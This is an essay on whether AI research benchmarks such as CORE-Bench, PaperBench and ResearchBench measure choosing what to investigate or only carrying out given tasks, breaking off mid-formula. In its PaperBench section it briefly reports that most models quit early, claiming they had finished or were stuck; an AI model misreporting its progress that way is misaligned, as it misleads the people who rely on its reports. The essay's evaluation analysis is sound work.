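# Whether AI research benchmarks measure choosing what to investigate or only carrying out given tasks

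## What setting a research direction means and how research benchmarks are built

AI research benchmarks score a language model on a piece of scientific or engineering work, such as repeating a published experiment or training a model to a target accuracy. People often treat these scores as a measure of research ability. Whether that is justified depends on which decisions the model made itself, because every project starts with choosing what to investigate, and the benchmark's designers may have already made that choice.

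In a hypothetical project, a hospital uses a model that flags likely pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model catches 90 of every 100 cases there, but only 70 of every 100 at a second hospital. Someone could give an AI system the model and the second hospital's images and ask it to get the figure back to 90. Or they could mention that the model is doing badly and leave the system to work out what, if anything, deserves study. A system might be very good at fixing the model but poor at finding what is worth studying, and a score on the fix would not measure the latter skill.

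Setting a research direction means deciding what to investigate, what would count as an answer, which approach to pursue and when to abandon it. Carrying out a given task means doing work for which someone else has set the goal and the measure of success.

### The decisions inside one project

In the hospital project the decisions run roughly from broad to narrow.

1. Which problem. The research group has a few months to spend. It could study the failure, build a tool for another disease, or drop the model and argue for hiring a radiologist.
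2. Which question. "Why does the model miss more cases here?" and "How do we restore the accuracy?" lead to different projects. So does "Could we have predicted the drop before installing it?"
3. What would count as an answer. Retraining on the second hospital's images might bring the figure back to 90 without anyone learning why it fell. A group that wants the cause needs a stricter condition, for instance that changing one factor and nothing else recovers the missed cases.
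4. Which hypothesis and method. The second hospital's scanner may produce a different contrast, or its patients may be older. Its radiologists may label borderline images as pneumonia where the first hospital's did not, in which case the model has not got worse at all.
5. Which experiment next. Two radiologists relabel 200 images, and the labels turn out to explain perhaps a third of the gap. The group can relabel more images or turn to the scanner.
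6. When to stop or start over. Three weeks of adjusting contrast have moved the figure from 70 to 72. Somebody has to judge whether the scanner idea needs another week or is dead.

The rest is execution: writing the training code, running it and tabulating the errors. But an agent told to get the figure back to 90 still picks a method and the next run, and abandons runs that make no progress, so it makes some of the narrower direction-setting decisions on the list. Because direction-setting is a matter of degree, it makes more sense to ask which of these decisions a test leaves to the agent than whether it tests direction-setting at all.

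Even the broadest research decisions can be shared between a person and an agent. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a system in which a human sets the research area in a sentence or two, and a coding agent writes candidate questions and picks one. When the area was computer science, one run produced 15 candidates, nine of them about computer systems, and the agent chose a study of workflow caches. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that open data could illuminate. The same model wrote 14 of its 15 candidates about societal problems and chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so Fujimura treats this as an observation rather than a controlled comparison. Still, it is hard to say that the agent alone set the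 direction of the water study. In an earlier run with no set area or selection procedure, the agent listed two candidates, chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had.

### Other versions of the same scale

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes three levels of work through an employee's career. A newcomer is given a specific fix to make, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced employee is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses how to reach it. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, for example what the team should build next quarter. In the hospital project, "get the figure back to 90" is a middle-level task.

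Anthropic says that Claude no longer needs a human to supply the method once it has a goal, but that large gaps persist in its choice of goals. It attributes the remaining human advantage to research taste, the skill of judging which questions, ideas and next steps are worth pursuing before the results are in. Anthropic also counts knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end as part of taste. Researchers make these judgements throughout a project, so taste is not confined to the senior level.

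King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, divides the scale more finely, into six levels of scientific autonomy. A level 0 system performs only the calculations, searches or transformations that someone requests. A level 3 system selects and runs experiments within a question and experimental space defined by humans, and a level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain. Only a level 5 system identifies important problems. King separates autonomy from merit, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial work. Fujimura's 12-minute run is a fair example of why autonomy does little to guarantee merit.

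A ladder often misdescribes laboratories, because it implies that whoever holds a high rung also holds all the lower ones. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) replaces the ladder with a profile of four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who physically carries it out, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A platform can choose its own experiments and still need an expert to identify what it has made. The profile also seems to suit benchmarks better. In the hospital project, an agent could choose the question and two radiologists could judge the answer, or the radiologists could choose the question and the agent could judge the answer.

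### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. The systems in research benchmarks are mostly agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a web browser and rented computers. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. A score measures the model and scaffold together. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in three scaffolds on the same 82 tasks and got success rates of 62.2%, 64.6% and 68.3%, the highest with the simplest scaffold. The highest and lowest scores differ by about five tasks, so chance may explain part of the gap, but gaps of that size often separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

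A benchmark built on the hospital project might look like this:

| Part | Hospital version | What it decides for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | Raise the share of pneumonia cases caught at the second hospital | The problem and the question |
| Starting materials | The model, its training code, 5,000 labelled images | Which hypotheses the agent can test |
| Budget | 24 hours and one graphics processor | How many dead ends it can afford |
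| Scoring rule | Share of cases caught in 1,000 hidden images | What counts as an answer |
| Human baseline | The result of two engineers under the same limits | Nothing; it gives the score a scale |

The starting materials limit what the agent can investigate. If it is given labels but no radiologist to redo them, it cannot confirm that the labels are the problem. It can only learn the second hospital's labelling habits, and the scoring rule will reward it for doing so.

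Scoring takes several forms. A verifier is a program that scores a result automatically, as in the table. A rubric is a list of conditions that a person or another model uses to grade a submission, so the work need not have a single correct output. Experts can also judge submissions without a rubric, which is the slowest and most expensive option. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, says that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. This is sensible advice for getting reliable scores, but it also pushes test-writers towards fixing the goal in advance, since two capable researchers could easily disagree about whether the hospital's failure deserved three months.

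Wang and colleagues sort their tasks by how much autonomy each demands. The top level, 13% of the tasks, is for ambiguous problems that the agent is meant to define for itself. But even these tasks come with an instruction file, a computing environment, a reference solution and a test script, as all the others do, so someone has decided what counts as passing before the agent starts.

Human baselines need to be interpreted as carefully as scores. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model must make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. This compares how well people and the model optimise a given program, but neither had to decide whether the program was worth speeding up.

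### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from a test. Research ability can't be observed directly either. The hospital benchmark may be a valid test of adapting an image model to new data, but that would not make its score a valid measure of research ability.

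*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well language-model benchmarks in general meet this standard. The Oxford-led review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. Keyword searches and automated screening cut these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon (the ability it was meant to measure), the task used to measure it, the metric, and the claims its authors made.

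Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% were scored at least partly by exact matching against a stored answer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release for the review, gives an example of the resulting error, in which a model scores well on multiple-choice medical exam questions and people credit it with a doctor's expertise.

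These figures describe the field's general habits and shouldn't be applied to any particular research benchmark. The articles run only to 2024, and the selection leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. The coding also involved judgement, and on 46 papers that reviewers coded twice, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

A benchmark's label is weak evidence of what the benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two reasoning tests often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, although they should have if the two kinds of test measured different things. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The study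 used only single-turn questions and did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise a model's scores on every test. It therefore doesn't show that research benchmarks have the same problem, but it does mean that agreement between two tests with "research" in their titles would be weak evidence that either one measures direction-setting.

### An unsolved problem is still someone's choice

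Contamination, where a test's answers appear in a model's training data or on the web it can search, also threatens validity because the agent may retrieve an answer instead of working it out. One defence is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) did this with ten questions from their own mathematical research, keeping the answers encrypted until the public had had time to try the questions.

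Such a test resembles full research in that the agent faces a problem with no public answer, but the agent does not choose the problem. Most of the ten questions were lemmas, intermediate results that the mathematicians had extracted from larger works, and recognising a lemma as a crucial step had itself taken significant effort. Abouzaid and colleagues state that they test only the last and most well-specified stage of research, in which the question and the framework already exist. They cite Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which became possible only after Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Hamilton a new kind of dynamics to explain how they change. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It divides mathematical research into six stages, and the systems it covers address problem solving and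 verification, while proposing conjectures belongs to an earlier stage, discovery.

The follow-up, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), tested four AI systems on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours, and at least two expert referees reviewed each solution. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, and one proof took a novel route that impressed the referees. These results are strong evidence about proving things, but Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure the ability to produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

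The same distinction applies to AI research. In a project that Anthropic describes, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap being studied, while two human researchers recovered roughly 23% in about a week, though the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents picked the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

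*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) goes further with what it calls shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent has to find its own approach and notice when that approach isn't working, but the question comes from people who had already judged it worth a paper.

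## How to tell which decisions a benchmark score depends on

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, write that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering rather than parts of research such as generating and prioritising ideas. That may be right about benchmarks as a group, but it doesn't settle what one particular score means. There is a way to check, in four steps:

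1. List the decisions that the work contains.
2. Mark who made each one: the benchmark's designer, the agent, or no one.
3. Ask whether a better choice would have raised the score.
4. Test that answer by changing where the direction comes from, while keeping the agent, the budget and the scoring the same.

Anyone with the benchmark's documentation can do steps 1 to 3. Step 4 needs new runs, although published experiments sometimes contain part of it.

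### Listing the decisions and who made them

A reasonable first step is to list the stages of research. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, divide research on the performance of computer systems into five stages: formulating the problem, building a way to evaluate solutions, designing a solution, evaluating it, and writing the paper. The AI systems they tested automate designing and evaluating solutions, while people still do the other three stages. Designing and evaluating solutions takes up roughly 40% of research time, according to their survey of over 30 researchers.

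When a benchmark scores stages of research separately, what the agent receives at the start of a stage affects which decisions that stage's score depends on. *MLR-Bench* (2025) separately scores generating an idea, writing a proposal, running experiments and writing the paper. The agent receives a full set of experimental results before writing the paper, so its paper-writing score doesn't depend on choosing experiments.

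But stages are too coarse, because the designer and the agent may each make some of the decisions within one stage. The hospital project's six decisions make a finer list. For the benchmark built on that project, the marking might look like this:

| Decision | Who made it | Would a better choice raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem | Designer | No, the agent can't change it |
| Which question | Designer | No, for the same reason |
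| What counts as an answer | Designer | No, for the same reason |
| Which hypothesis and method | Agent, within the supplied materials | Probably |
| Which experiment next | Agent | Yes, if 24 hours allows only a few runs |
| When to stop or start over | Agent, up to the time limit | Only if the time saved pays for a better run |
| Whether both hospitals label borderline images alike | No one | No, and it could lower the score |

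Decisions settled by default are easy to miss because the documentation doesn't mention them. Here the designer accepted the second hospital's labels as they were, so an agent that kept to the first hospital's standard would lose points.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) separates the agent's decisions from those made for it. Every agent gets the same task description, codebase and list of files it may edit, and shared software handles the code editing and experiments. The agent controls only what to try next. The paper compares six agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all using GPT-5.4 with 100 steps per run. An elaborate tree search and a simple rule that keeps a change only if it improves the result scored almost the same, with average improvements of 0.193 and 0.192 of the metric's full range. Both were well ahead of the other four agents, so the score depends on how an agent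 picks its next experiment. However, people wrote those search strategies, so part of the credit for the choice belongs to the scaffold's author, not the model.

### Would a better choice raise the score?

A decision can greatly affect a research result without affecting how agents compare. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested systems that use language models to write and improve programs that produce numerical bounds for mathematical problems. On one problem, where a smaller bound is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem to search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, including one that just sampled programs from a language model and kept the best.

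The formulation mattered far more than the search, and domain experts supply the formulation. A score on the original version therefore doesn't measure whether a system could have found the better formulation. The same would be true of "which question" in the table above. Studying the labels might be the best use of the hospital's data, but no agent can earn points for proposing it.

### Swapping the source of direction

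Reading the documentation gives a guess about which decisions affect the score. To test the guess, researchers can run the same agent several times with the same budget and scoring, and change only who sets the direction. The agent follows its own direction in some runs, one picked at random from a list of plausible directions in others, and an expert's in the rest. In the hospital case the list might include correcting the contrast, reweighting for patients' age and retraining on the new images. The average scores then go into a ratio:

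(own − random) / (expert − random)

This ratio is an illustration, not an established metric, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the agent averages 62 when an expert chooses its direction, 45 when it chooses its own, and 44 when the direction is random. The ratio is (45 − 44) / (62 − 44), or 1/18. The agent's own choices therefore close about 6% of the gap between random and expert direction, which a reader couldn't tell from the 45 alone.

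The ratio's denominator, the 18-point gap between expert and random direction, is enough to show that the score depends on direction, unless the expert's directions were also easier to carry out. If the expert had averaged 45 too, either the score would hardly depend on direction or the expert would have chosen badly. In both cases, the agent's ratio would mean little.

*AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions similar to two of the three. Its agent had 12 hours to improve each of six recommendation systems, which predict what a user will click on or want next, and was scored on a hidden test set. In one condition, the agent brainstormed eight ideas at a time and pursued two or three. In another, it received a library of ideas from conference papers and winning competition entries. Over three runs per task, the agent scored 13.35% higher on average with the library.

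Nearly all of that gain came from three tasks, where the library improved the result by 22% to 30%. On the other three it added about 2% or less. At least one of those started close to the maximum possible score, which left little room for any direction to help. So even within one benchmark, some tasks may depend on direction much more than others. The experiment had no random condition, so we can't tell whether the agent's own ideas were better than random ones. The agent also still picked from the library, so the people who compiled it set only part of the direction.

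### Where the ratio misleads

The result depends on who writes the random list. If several hopeless directions on the list lower the random average from 44 to 20, the ratio rises from 1/18 (about 6%) to 25/42 (about 60%), even though the agent has done nothing differently. It would help if people who haven't seen the agent's choices wrote the list, and if it were published with the result.

A message can raise a score even if it contains no new ideas. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an adviser, a second model that it could ask for ideas, on 22 of the easier tasks in a set of machine-learning contests. The average score was 69.7 without the adviser and 80.1 with it. When a fixed message saying that there were no suggestions replaced the adviser, the score was 68.7. With a fixed message telling the agent to keep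 improving its solution, it was 75.0. That gain is about half of the adviser's, though the paper calls it slight, and the message gave no direction except to keep working. In a swap, the agent should therefore receive its own direction as a message in the same form as the random and expert ones, because otherwise it would be the only condition without a message.

An expert's direction may also be easier to execute, particularly if it is detailed. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, asked agents to shorten the training of a small language model, starting from successive records in a public competition. Some runs included a description of the change that had produced the next record. Without one, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. With a pseudocode description, o3-mini recovered 40% to 43%, depending on the scaffold.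 With a prose description, it recovered 16% to 26%.

Both descriptions give the same direction, so the pseudocode probably helped mostly with execution. Comparing pseudocode with no hint at all would have made the whole benefit look like it came from direction.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Another model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, generally did worse with a single description than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to implement complex changes and produced buggy code. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise reports that many ideas from models looked promising but could not be successfully executed. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes one remedy, recruiting skilled researchers to carry out both human and AI ideas. This reduces the effect of unreliable coding agents, but a skilled researcher may repair a weak idea while carrying it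 out, and the result no longer describes the agent as a whole.

Finally, the ratio is unstable when expert and random scores are close. If the expert score is 46 and the random score is 44, an agent that scores 45 closes half the gap, but one point of luck would raise that to the whole gap or lower it to none.

The ratio would not work for the results in *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on seven research competitions. Scores were scaled so that 0 is a simple baseline and 100 is the best human entry. GPT-4o averaged 5.4 without supplied ideas and 3.5 with ideas from top competitors and research papers. There was no random condition, but the agent's ratio would have been 4.8 with a random score of 3 and −2.8 with a random score of 4.

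The odd ordering comes from one competition, on predicting rainfall, where GPT-4o scored 47.5 without supplied ideas and 12.3 with them. If rainfall is left out, the averages become −1.6 without the human ideas and 2.1 with them. Each figure is also the best of eight attempts, so one lucky run can raise it. It therefore seems wise to report the three raw averages for every task and to treat the ratio as a summary of them. Dividing by the metric's full range, as Zou and colleagues do, keeps the denominator stable, but the score then doesn't show how much a better direction could have added.

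### How direction enters a test unnoticed

A benchmark can appear to leave a decision to the agent while some part of the set-up has already made it, or most of it. These are the places to look:

- Hints in the prompt. One of the systems that Gideoni and colleagues tested came with a default prompt for packing 26 circles into a square. It included a list headed "Key directions to explore", which suggested circles of different sizes and a particular software package. The system reached the known bound in three runs out of three with this prompt, and in one out of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs is very few, but nothing else in the set-up changed.
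- Hints during the run. When one search by Cheng and colleagues stalled, they added a hint about proportional allocation, and the model arrived at an 18th-century method for dividing seats in Congress. Their paper also presents this method as an example of AI borrowing from a distant field. At least in the hinted run, a person had supplied much of the direction.
- A rubric that follows one paper's route. Suppose a published study fixed the hospital's problem by correcting the contrast, and the rubric awards points for each step of that correction. An agent that had the images relabelled would score badly even if its explanation were better. Zhao and colleagues measure how closely an agent's code resembles the human record-holder's, alongside its speed. That suits a test of reproduction, but a different method that was just as fast could get a low similarity score.
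- A short menu. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better. Guessing gets half of such questions right, and someone else has already come up with both ideas.
- A starting codebase that suggests the method. Cheng and colleagues looked for ways to schedule cloud-computing jobs before a deadline. The search did better from a simple program than from a stronger published one, which restricted what it explored. A codebase can also rule out questions. The agents in *MLRC-Bench* may edit only the folder that contains the method, so they can't change the evaluation even if they find a fault in it.
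- A reading list. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compares ideas that a model forms from a supplied list of papers with ideas for which it finds the evidence itself. Searching for its own evidence helped strong models and hurt weak ones, according to the model that graded the ideas. The supplied list seems to have been doing some of the weak models' work.
- An order to continue. When an agent in *AutoRSE* finishes early, a prepared prompt makes it go on until the 12 hours are over. This equalises the budgets, but it also means that the agent doesn't decide when to stop.

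None of these makes a benchmark bad. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding hints when a search stalls, which is sensible if the aim is a faster algorithm. The hints are a problem only when someone credits the agent with choosing the whole direction of the search.

### Doesn't every task contain some choice?

One could object that the check relies on a distinction that doesn't exist, because even fixing a broken script involves deciding where to look first. Every benchmark would then measure choosing what to investigate to some extent.

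Every task involves choices, but a score measures how good a choice is only if better choices score higher. If every reasonable method in the hospital benchmark caught 85 or 86 of every 100 cases, an agent that chose its method well would score about the same as one that chose badly, even if the log showed both weighing several methods.

Code-evolution systems use elaborate methods to choose which earlier program to build on. In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, a baseline that built on randomly chosen working programs did at least as well as one such system on six of nine mathematical problems. Although the system made choices throughout, its scores on most of the problems were not evidence that it chose better than chance.

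A score that varies with one choice is evidence only about that choice. *FML-bench* measures differences in how well agents pick the next experiment. It can't show which agent would have asked a better question, because it gives them all the same one.

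## What replication benchmarks measure

Replication benchmarks start from a published study, so the study's authors have already chosen the problem and the question. The benchmarks differ in how much of the study the agent receives. It may get the code, only the text, or only the raw data and some related papers. The less it gets, the more it has to decide for itself.

### Rerunning a paper's code

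*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with each paper used at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find figures in it. At the middle level, it receives instructions and a file that sets up the right software. At the hardest level, it has to install the software, work out which command to run and find the results, such as a neural network's test accuracy at a certain point in training. To pass a task, the agent must answer every question correctly. The designers took the correct answers from three runs of their own.

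The original paper specifies the question, the method and the experiments, and the benchmark's designers decide what counts as an answer. The agent decides how to get old software working and when to give up on one way of installing it. Better choices raise the score, but they are choices about how to carry out a given task.

When CORE-Bench launched, the best agent scored 21% on its hardest level. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed GPT-5 at 26.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold. In December, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the standard scaffold. It scored 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and 95% after the designers corrected grading errors and removed a task that had become impossible. Anthropic dates this saturation to fifteen months after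 launch.

The score rose from 42% to 78% with the same model, while an older model, Opus 4.1, scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct technique that the designers hadn't expected, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. The designers hadn't noticed this problem when top scores were around 20%. This test is narrow, and fixed answers are likely to penalise valid approaches more often where agents have more freedom to choose their direction.

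### Rebuilding a paper from its text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents had to write all the software from scratch, run the experiments and match the results. They could browse the web but not look at the papers' original code.

For each paper, the designers and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric as a tree. The root is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's main contributions, and the leaves are small requirements that a submission passes or fails. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total. Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the result matches the paper's. Every item has a weight for its importance, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

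Suppose a published study restored the pneumonia model's accuracy by correcting the contrast of the second hospital's images. The rubric for replicating it might have two branches, the correction (weight 3) and a trial at a third hospital (weight 1). The first branch has three leaves: the code is right (weight 1), the experiment ran (weight 1), and the model again caught 90 of every 100 cases (weight 2). An agent that passes the first two leaves but gets the wrong figure scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 on that branch. If it never starts the second branch, its total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.375, or 37.5%.

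The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to judge from the paper which results matter most. When time is short, good judgement earns more points. This gives the agent some room to prioritise, but only among the paper's findings.

At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main experiment, 21.0%. A language model graded the attempts and agreed fairly well with human graders (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). For the human baseline, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning made three attempts at each paper in a small subset. On three papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Counting only the best of three attempts favors the humans somewhat. Early on, o1 was ahead, but it mostly stopped improving after the first hour, while the humans kept improving and overtook it after about a day.

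Most of the models also quit early, claiming that they had finished or were stuck. Starace and colleagues therefore tried a scaffold that prevented models from finishing early and told them to work in small steps. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, while Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. The prompts changed along with the stopping rule, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, o1's original score probably depended a good deal on when it chose to stop, which is one of the narrower decisions about direction.

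Current performance on PaperBench is harder to judge because several later systems report scores on a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports a score of 73.7 on all 20 papers, slightly above the 73.5 of an earlier system, DeepCode. *DeepCode* (2025) reports that its system averaged 75.9 on three of the papers, compared with 72.4 for the best human attempts. These scores aren't comparable to the 21.0% from launch, because o1 had already scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and its results on the two versions were only weakly correlated.

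Alibaba claims a much higher PaperBench score of 93 for its Qwen3.8-Max model, the highest in a comparison with other leading models, according to The Decoder. If that score is for the full version, the benchmark is close to saturated. But the original code for almost all the papers was online, and Starace and colleagues warned that contamination could inflate future models' scores.

Results differ in other fields. In *PRBench* (2026), which uses physics papers, the best agent scored 34%, and no agent completed any task from reading the paper to producing correct numbers. The agents were much better at understanding the methods than at reproducing the data.

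### One replication task, decision by decision

In *ResearchBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) turned 22 astrophysics papers into 121 tasks with help from the papers' authors. One task is based on a study that fitted a flexible curve to show how often pairs of black holes merge at each mass of the heavier one. The agent receives the output of the fit and the paper with its key numbers hidden, and has to locate the curve's peaks.

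| Decision | Who made it | Would a better choice raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem | The paper: how the masses of merging black holes are distributed | No |
| Which question | The task: where the three peaks lie between 5 and 100 solar masses | No |
| What counts as an answer | The task: a median and a 90% interval for each peak, within a set tolerance | No |
| Which hypothesis and method | The paper: one type of curve, with a minimum mass of 5 | No, and another curve might move the peaks out of tolerance |
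| Which step next | Agent: how to read the files, rebuild the curve and find its peaks | Yes, if it avoids errors |
| When to stop or start over | Agent, up to six hours or a token limit | Yes, if more work would fix a mistake |
| Whether a different curve would also have three peaks | No one | No |

The instructions state that there are three peaks, a number the original astronomers presumably had to discover. An agent that doubted this number and spent its time fitting other curves might be doing good astrophysics, but it would get no credit.

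The task is still demanding. The best model, o3, averaged 20.3% on the benchmark, and experts who read the agents' logs found both basic statistical mistakes and subtle ones that perhaps only a specialist would notice. o3's runs lasted 17 minutes on average, so agents did decide when to stop, and they often decided badly.

### When the paper is incomplete or wrong

A replicator has to use more judgement when the paper leaves something out, such as how the authors cleaned the data. PaperBench addresses such gaps with an addendum in which the original authors clarify their paper. This makes the grading fairer, but it also removes decisions that anyone replicating the paper outside a benchmark would have to make.

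*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) treats filling these gaps as the skill to be tested. It compares how well the agent's code and the official code perform, and experts rate how faithfully the agent followed the method and settings. A good guess is therefore one that agrees with the original authors. Guessing well takes expertise, but it is closer to working out what someone else decided than to making a good decision oneself. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) has the agent write down its assumptions and measures how its judgement varies between independent runs, which at least makes these choices visible.

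Replication requires more judgment when a rerun disagrees with the paper. Suppose the paper reports that the corrected model catches 90 of every 100 cases, but the agent's rerun catches 84. The agent may have made a mistake, the paper may have left out a setting, or the claim may be false. To find out which, the agent has to pick a hypothesis, choose an experiment that would distinguish it from the others, and decide when the evidence is good enough. These are most of the decisions that the hospital project required.

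CORE-Bench is designed to avoid disagreements between a paper's claims and its code's output. Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they could rerun successfully, and they grade the agent against the code's output rather than the paper's claims. They saw no need for irreproducible papers because they were testing whether agents can run code. That's reasonable, but such disagreements are common. In a 2022 challenge to reproduce machine-learning papers, participants fully reproduced only 18 of the 28 that came with code and data. They couldn't fully reproduce six of the others even after talking to the authors.

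*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls CORE-Bench's choice of papers a selection bias and describes two benchmarks that leave more to the agent. In REPRO-Bench, the agent rates how well a paper's findings hold up on a scale from 1 to 4, and the designers deliberately included weak papers. In ReplicatorBench, the agent looks for new data and then judges whether a claim meets criteria people registered in advance. In both, somebody else still picks the claim, but the agent can no longer assume the paper is right.

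### Rediscovering a hidden paper

*ResearchClawBench* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) hides the target paper from the agent entirely. The agent gets a task description, raw data and related literature, and writes a research report. The 40 tasks cover ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience. Experts built a rubric for each task from the hidden paper, and GPT-5.1 grades the report against that rubric. A score of 50 means the report's evidence is as strong as the paper's, and a higher score means it is stronger. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5.

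Some tasks leave the method and the experiments to the agent, but others include the method or the result in their descriptions. One chemistry task requires the agent to build Kolmogorov-Arnold graph neural networks, the architecture that the target paper introduced. The description of an astronomy task on measuring how fast the universe is expanding includes the paper's answer, 73.50 ± 0.81. The average of 21.5 therefore combines tasks that leave the agent quite different decisions.

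Xu and colleagues recognised the risk of penalising good work that departs from the paper. They say they treat each paper as a reference study, not an answer key, and that a report can in principle beat it. But each rubric item comes from a particular result or figure in the target paper, and the judge looks for the technical keywords that go with it. A sound study that took a different approach might contain few of those keywords.

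In one physics task, for example, agents had to estimate how faithfully a quantum computer had run a set of random circuits. One agent, OpenClaw, calculated the most direct measure and correctly found that fidelity falls as circuits get deeper. It scored 47 out of 50 on one rubric item but only 27.45 overall, which was still the best score of any agent on the task. Its report lacked several analyses in the target paper, including a model that predicts fidelity by counting the circuit's operations. Some of these are checks that any careful physicist would want, but others may just reflect the authors' choices about how to make their case.

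Xu and colleagues also categorized the failures in 280 runs. One of the main categories is experiment design mismatch, where the agent's protocol, data processing, baseline or validation differed from the target paper's. The category doesn't distinguish blunders from defensible alternatives. Given the low scores, most of the reports were probably weak, and many missed the central finding or had evidence that didn't match the paper's. Experts who hadn't read the target paper could grade the mismatched reports on their merits to find out how many were sound.

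*NatureBench* (2026) gives agents the same scientific problem as a published paper and scores them on whether they match or beat the paper's best reported result. This gives them more freedom over the method, but it only works when the paper's achievement can be expressed as a number.

### Replication as a prerequisite

Most designers of these benchmarks don't claim to test the ability to choose what to investigate, and it would be unfair to fault their benchmarks for leaving it out. Siegel and colleagues call reproduction a necessary step towards agents that can do novel research, partly because new work often has to rerun older methods for comparison. Ye and colleagues call it a prerequisite for original work and say that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to design new projects. Anthropic also describes what CORE-Bench tests as a prerequisite.

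Starace and colleagues write that a model with a high PaperBench score would have a "non-trivial capacity to tackle real-world, open-ended ML research tasks". OpenAI lists a version of PaperBench under "AI Self-Improvement" in its report on GPT-5.2-Codex. It therefore matters how much we can infer about a model's ability to do open-ended research from its meeting a prerequisite, the ability to replicate papers.

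If replication is a strict prerequisite, every agent that can do original research can also replicate. The chance that an agent can do original research, given that it passed, is then

P(original | pass) = P(original) / P(pass)

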